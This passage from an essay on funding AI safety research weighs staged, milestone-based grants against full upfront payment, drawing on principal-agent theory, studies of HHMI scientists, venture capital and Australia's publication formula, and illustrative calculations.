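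The funder then needs a rule to decide who gets the full review. It might require a full review if a group wants much more money, has lost a key researcher, has missed a binding milestone or is doing work that could cause harm. Other groups would get something like the lenient review that did well earlier. Coefficient Giving already does a little of this by sometimes skipping the first stage of its process when a renewal isn't much larger than the previous grant.

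Funders could also share reviews. One commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why particular organizations still had funding gaps. That would help the fund distinguish a group that Coefficient Giving had rejected from one it hadn't yet considered. Another commenter pointed out that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers, though it may be hard to find AI specialists who are independent.

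If funders share too much, they will make the same mistakes. Suppose three funders each run the good review separately, their errors are independent, and any one of them would pay for the whole renewal. A good organization would be denied renewal only 0.1% of the time, but a weak one would be renewed 66% of the time. If all three relied on one shared review, those rates would be 10% and 30%. Because wrongly rejecting a good organization does so much harm, funders should share facts, such as accounts, staff changes and experts' written comments, but decide separately.

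The cheapest remedy for a slow review is an automatic extension. The agreement could require the funder to keep paying $50,000 a month from the promised decision date until it decides, with those payments deducted from any renewal. If 30% of reviews run two months late, the extra payments to organizations that the funder eventually stops funding would cost about $14,000 on average. Without the extension, good organizations would lose two months of work whenever the review was late, at an average cost of $36,000. The clause also gives the funder a reason to hurry, because delays would cost it money.

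## Whether milestones produce legible but shallow work

In the earlier example, an interpretability group has to submit predictions for ten AI models by month 7. Until then, it could make its detector more accurate on models like those ten. It could also study whether goals that researchers deliberately train into a model resemble ones that arise by accident, or look for a completely different way to catch a deceptive model. Only the work on accuracy helps it meet the milestone.

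People who distrust milestones expect a group whose funding depends on them to shift its effort to whatever the funder counts. They also expect it to split its work into small pieces, publish too early, and choose safer projects, because a bold one could leave it with nothing to show at the review. Even if every result is genuine, the research may be worth less than it could have been.

The risk of shallow work is an objection to staging only if milestones make it worse than full payment would. A group that receives all $1.2 million at the start still needs another grant after month 24, and its researchers still want papers on their CVs, so it already has reasons to produce legible output, meaning work whose existence and apparent quality an outsider can see quickly. Under staging, the group feels that pressure a year earlier, with $600,000 at stake.

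### When the funder can measure only some of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of this problem, beginning with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

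In the model, a worker divides time between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If we ignore the worker's dislike of risk, the best bonus for a measured task is the value of that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an hour spent building a benchmark is worth $100, and an hour spent checking whether the benchmark measures the right thing is worth $150. The best bonus is $25 an hour if each extra hour of building displaces half an hour of checking, and zero if it displaces 40 minutes.

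Holmstrom and Milgrom get a stronger result when the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. Their example is a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily check whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail, and a careless job has no value. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the owner likes. If there is any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all those hours into speed. So a fixed fee is best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

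Sometimes the two kinds of work support each other. If an hour of building the benchmark leads researchers to spend 20 more minutes asking what it measures, the best bonus rises to $150, which is more than that work is worth by itself. So a funder needs to know whether work towards a milestone displaces the rest of the research or stimulates it. Testing a detector on models that somebody else has prepared probably does some of both.

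Grant milestones should distort research less than the bonuses in this model, because a milestone pays once, while the bonuses grow with every extra unit of measured work. A group that can meet its milestone in two months earns nothing more by spending a third month on it, although nervous founders may do so to be safe. Most founders of safety organizations also care whether their research is good. A milestone that takes up most of the year is much more dangerous, because it leaves little time for work the funder doesn't count.

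### Why early failure has to be affordable

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains why researchers might choose safer projects. In the model, a researcher can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one that is less likely to work at first but might turn out to be better.

Suppose a group attempts one project a year for two years, using either a familiar method or a new one. The familiar method works 80% of the time. The new method has a 70% chance of always working and a 30% chance of never working. A group that tries the new method first, and switches to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.64 successes. A group that uses the familiar method both times can expect 1.60.

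Now suppose the funder ends the grant if the first project fails. Starting with the new method gives 1.40 successes on average, and using the familiar one gives 1.44. Even a group that cares only about successful research will now choose the familiar method. Researchers who want to keep their jobs have another reason to choose it, because it gives them an 80% chance of a second year instead of 70%.

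Manso derives the cheapest contract that persuades a researcher to explore. It pays nothing for success in the first period, because the familiar method is more likely to succeed then. It pays for two successes in a row, and for a success after a failure.

The contract may even pay for early failure if exploring takes the researcher much more effort than routine work. In the example, a failed first year is 1.5 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, while two successes are only about 1.1 times as likely, so early failure is better evidence that the researcher tried something new. The contract also needs a large reward for later success to stop researchers from collecting the failure payment without working.

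A chain of short contracts can motivate routine work as well as a long one, but Manso proves that it can't match the best contract for exploration. If a new method is burdensome enough to the researcher, no chain of short contracts will get them to try it. This is a problem for a funder that makes 12-month grants and promises nothing more, because founders have to guess how the funder will treat an early failure.

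In Manso's model, full payment isn't always best, because the threat of losing funding discourages idleness as well as exploration. The threat can help or hurt, depending on whether idleness or too little exploration is the bigger problem. The model assumes that everyone can recognize success by the end of the second period, which is often untrue of alignment research.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. Some people received a fixed wage, some a share of all their profits, and some a share of their profits from the second half only. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that people paid a share of second-half profits ended up in the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for those on a fixed wage and 40% for those who shared in profits throughout.

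Players paid a fixed wage did better than those paid continuous rewards, which is encouraging for funders that pay in full. But the players saw their profits after each decision and knew that profit was the goal, while a safety group may wait years to learn whether its idea was good.

Experienced managers also give up value to meet targets. Manso cites a 2005 survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project rather than miss the current quarter's earnings forecast.

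### Scientists with more room to fail

The best-known evidence on funding researchers patiently comes from the life sciences. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research funder. HHMI appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction freely. Its first review is fairly lenient, and HHMI gives scientists it drops about two years to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds a specific project for three to five years and is less forgiving of poor results when the scientist applies for renewal.

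Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists beforehand, then measured how each group's work changed. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published more flops, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

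This is strong evidence that HHMI's approach as a whole works for the people it chooses, but weaker evidence about milestones. HHMI looks for scientists who are about to do something important, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. HHMI also offers generous funding, prestige and useful feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from its lenient review.

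HHMI also knows much more about the people it funds than a seed funder does, because its scientists already have track records. Most of them could stay at their universities if HHMI dropped them. In the earlier calculation, a funder that was more than 55% confident in an organization did best by paying in full, and HHMI is presumably well above that. A funder therefore can't infer from HHMI's success how to fund two unknown founders who it thinks have a 40% chance of being good.

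Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, looked for a similar effect among venture capitalists. They measured each investor's tolerance by how long it had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, judged by their patents and how often later patents cited them. The difference was greatest for companies at high risk of failing. They also ran several tests to check that the result wasn't due to innovative companies choosing tolerant investors.

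The study's main weakness is that it includes only companies that reached the stock market. A tolerant investor might back a few more innovative winners but also waste a lot of money on companies that never went public. A grantmaker deciding whether to be tolerant needs to know about both. The study's measure of tolerance is also imperfect, since an investor may keep funding a failing company out of inattention.

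### Startups that copy what investors know

Founders may choose safer or more familiar work before any funder has set them a milestone. Xiyue Li (2023), in *Startup Catering to Venture Capitalists*, studied the first patent applications of 62,088 American startups between 2007 and 2018. Li used the wording of the abstracts to measure how closely each application resembled earlier ones by the startup's own inventors and, separately, earlier ones by companies that venture capitalists had already backed.

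Li classed 7,669 patent applications as "catering" because they were unlike the inventors' own earlier work but similar to what investors already knew. Among startups that had moved away from their inventors' earlier work, those that catered were 9.3 percentage points less likely to have their patent granted within three years. The average approval rate was 48.2%. Once granted, their patents received about as many citations as those of the other startups.

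Founders have a reason to cater to investors. Applications that were one standard deviation more similar to investors' earlier projects were 27% more likely to get venture capital. Catering was less common in fields where the patent office decided quickly. Li's explanation is that a quick decision gives founders another way to learn whether their idea is good, so they depend less on investors' opinions.

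The result may partly reflect how patents work. An invention that closely resembles earlier ones is more likely to be refused a patent for lack of novelty, even if it would be useful. Li also infers founders' motives from the text of their applications, and some founders may have changed fields because the new one was more promising. The study shows a correlation and doesn't involve milestones.

It still suggests that paying in full wouldn't solve the whole problem. Before they apply for a seed grant, founders can choose a topic they think the grantmaker understands. The pressure to do this is probably greater in AI safety than in most industries, because a new group has few other ways to prove that its idea is good.

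### Australia's disputed publication formula

Critics of research targets have often cited Australia, where the government began in the mid-1990s to count publications when dividing research money among universities. Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* reports that each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 to a university from 1995 to 2000. Every qualifying paper earned the same amount, regardless of its quality.

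Linda Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) found that Australia's share of the papers in a major scientific index had risen by 25% in a decade. Over the same period, Australia fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in how often other researchers cited its work. Butler attributed the extra papers to the funding formula. In related work, Butler found that the number of papers grew fastest in lower-impact journals.

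The timing makes it hard to blame the formula for the fall in citations. Australia dropped from sixth to tenth between 1988 and 1993, before the formula began to reward publications in 1995. Universities may have expected the change, but most of the papers behind the decline were probably under way before anyone could respond to it.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (*Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, 2017) repeated Butler's analysis with data covering more years and rejected its main conclusion. They found that Australia's share of publications and the quality of its research both increased after the reforms. They concluded that if paying for output had any effect on quality, the effect was positive.

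Researchers also disagreed about Norway, which counted publications too but gave more credit for better ones. Some had concluded that its system worked better than Australia's. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), van den Besselaar and Sandström replied that this conclusion contradicted those researchers' own evidence.

Neither side can show what Australian science would have been like without the formula. The formula was one of several changes in the period, and Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* notes that it also rewarded other things, such as graduate student numbers. The Australian case therefore doesn't prove that targets ruin research. It is also a loose comparison for a seed grant, because about $1,000 paid to a large university is a much weaker incentive than $600,000 on which a small nonprofit depends.

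### Legible and illegible problems in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers worry that the easiest work to recognize may address the wrong problems. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system while it remains unsolved. They may still release a system with an illegible problem because the problem is obscure or hard to understand.

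A commenter suggested that legible problems might include jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists problems that may be harder to see, including the risk that AI systems will make catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

Dai argues that solving legible problems can have little value or do harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution before they release a powerful system, finding one brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible problems. Dai adds that problems leaders can't see are probably also hard for researchers and funders to see, so few people work on them. If Dai is right, a funder that rewards quick progress on jailbreaks could be paying a talented group for work that does harm.

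Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release their systems regardless, solving a well-known problem makes those systems safer without bringing their release forward.

Dai also describes a counterargument from Paul Christiano. Aligning AI systems far more capable than today's may be an illegible problem, but researchers may first have to do the legible work of learning to align today's models. Dai answers that there may be even less legible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on.

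Making a problem legible is different from producing legible output. A group can write a clear report about a neglected problem, and Dai considers making such a problem legible almost as good as solving it. A funder could test whether the report does this by asking five people who advise AI companies or governments to read it, then checking whether they can explain the problem and what they would do differently.

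Milestones are harder to set for a group that is still confused about the problem it is studying. It may need a year to work out what question to ask, with only notes to show outsiders. It can easily abandon the problem for one that will produce a paper by month 12. If a funder wants to support such work, it should probably choose the people carefully and pay the full grant upfront.

### What can go wrong without milestones

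Work that outsiders can see has benefits beyond pleasing a funder. Other researchers can rerun a published experiment, find its mistakes and build on it. If a five-person group closes after two years, the ideas it never wrote down may be lost. Writing up a result also helps researchers notice gaps in their argument that they might miss when discussing it only with colleagues who already agree.

Groups without deadlines can also drift, because refining a theory for another month is often more pleasant than running the test that might disprove it. If a well-chosen milestone prevents this and makes a good group's work 5% more valuable, the gain from the good review rises from $116,000 to $188,000. The funder may get some of the same benefit by agreeing on a date for the test and paying regardless of the result.

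Renewing grants without milestones also gives more weight to reputation and personal ties. AI safety is a small field where grantmakers and founders often know each other. Grantmakers may believe they are judging the research when they are giving a friend the benefit of the doubt.

Suppose half of new groups have friends among the grantmakers. Good groups with friends pass an informal review 95% of the time, and weak ones 60%. Without friends, good groups pass 70% of the time and weak ones 15%. Overall, 82.5% of good groups and 37.5% of weak ones pass. Staging then loses $13,000 on average, whereas it gained $116,000 with the good review.

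The figures are made up, but they illustrate why an unknown founder might prefer a written milestone to a friendly conversation. HHMI's approach of backing outstanding people depends on the funder being able to recognize them. In a young field, a funder that tries to copy this approach may end up backing the people it already knows.

### How much distortion staging can survive

The earlier calculation for the $1.2 million nonprofit assumed that staging didn't change the research. Now suppose that working toward the milestone reduces the value of a good organization's work from $4 million to $3.6 million. Suppose also that weak organizations learn what the funder wants, so 60% of them pass the good review instead of 30%.

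| | No distortion | With distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by stopping weak organizations | $252,000 | $144,000 |
| Lost by stopping good organizations | $136,000 | $120,000 |
| Lost because good organizations do less valuable work | $0 | $160,000 |
| Gain from staging, before review costs | $116,000 | −$136,000 |

The largest loss comes from good organizations that pass their milestone reviews. Their funder would not see the loss, because they have done everything it asked.

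Value can fall by 10% even if only a few groups do worse work. Suppose, as before, that one good organization in four is worth $10 million and the others $2 million each. The average falls by 10% if one in five of the exceptional organizations gives up its unusual idea for an ordinary project worth $2 million.

If 30% of weak organizations pass their milestones, staging breaks even when good organizations lose about 8% of their value, or roughly two months' work over two years. If 60% pass, it breaks even at a loss of about 0.6%, or four days' work. Milestones that weak organizations can easily meet are therefore hardly ever worth any distortion of good organizations' work.

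Nobody has measured this loss in AI safety, and an experiment would be difficult. A funder could randomly choose which groups to pay in full and which to pay in stages, then compare the value of their work. But a few organizations are worth so much more than the rest that the experiment would need nearly 1,200 good organizations paid each way to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. A more practical experiment would compare how the two sets of groups spend their time, how often they change direction and how many failed ideas they report.

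### Signs that a group is working for the milestone

Several patterns should make a grantmaker curious, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| What the grantmaker notices | What may be happening | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most output appears just before a review | The group is timing its work for the funder | Conference deadlines fall at the same time |
| One study becomes three short papers | The group wants a longer list of publications | The findings interest different readers |
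| The group never reports a failed idea | It chooses only safe experiments or hides failures | It has been lucky, or is still building its tools |
| The hardest question in the original plan disappears | The group doubts it can answer it before the review | It has found a better question |
| Senior researchers spend weeks polishing a demonstration | The group cares more about the funder than the research | Outside users need the demonstration |

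A grantmaker can ask the founders what they would have done in the past six months if no payment had depended on a milestone. If the answer is very different from what they did, the milestone is probably at fault, and the grantmaker should change it without penalizing the founders for being honest. It also helps to ask a researcher who isn't a founder which piece of the group's work they would drop.

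The timing often helps show why a group dropped a hard question. A group that drops it after an experiment goes badly has probably learned something, but if it does so two weeks after signing the agreement, the milestone is a more likely reason.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make fewer milestones binding. If a milestone diverts a good group from better work for one week, the group loses about $38,000 of value. Averaged across good and weak groups, the loss is about $15,000. The milestone is worth adding only if it helps the funder stop funding at least another 4% of weak groups without dropping any more good ones. A routine publication requirement may well not achieve this.

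A funder can also judge a sample of the group's ordinary work. The group might keep a short note on each month's research, including failures. The funder would then choose three of the year's 12 notes at random, and two experts would discuss them with the researchers. If the group had done nothing of substance in three of the 12 months, the sample would have a 62% chance of including at least one of them. At four hours per note and $150 an hour, each expert would cost $1,800. Researchers may dislike having strangers read their rough notes, and some will start polishing them, so the funder should make clear that it doesn't expect finished prose.

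Protected exploratory time lets researchers spend, say, one day a week on anything relevant without reporting on it. For the $1.2 million nonprofit, this is $120,000 of the first year's budget. If a good group's exploratory work is only half as valuable as its planned work, the funder loses $80,000 on average over the year, and if it is one and a half times as valuable, the funder gains the same amount. The time is protected only if the group can meet its milestones in the other four days, because otherwise the researchers will give up the free day as soon as they fall behind.

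Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A safety group could tie some money to an engineer's software and pay a theorist unconditionally. This would be awkward for two founders who both do everything, but it becomes easier as the group grows.

The funder could instead make only the group's expansion depend on the milestone. For example, it could guarantee $400,000 of the second payment, enough to keep a smaller team together, and hold back $200,000 for new hires and computing. With the good review, the funder would save $84,000 on average from weak groups instead of $252,000. But a good group that missed its milestone would stay open, so its founders could take more risks.

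A lenient first renewal is closer to what HHMI does. At month 12, the funder uses the lenient review from the earlier calculation, and it leaves the demanding one until the end of the second year. In that calculation, the lenient review gained $22,000 less than the good one, but the difference disappears if preparing for the stricter review reduces the value of a good group's work by just 1.5%, or about 11 days over two years.

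A lenient renewal can encourage bolder research only if the funder promises it at the start. Founders who learn in month 12 that the funder would have forgiven a failure have already spent the year avoiding one. The funder could also state in the agreement that the first review will not compare the group's number of papers with anyone else's.
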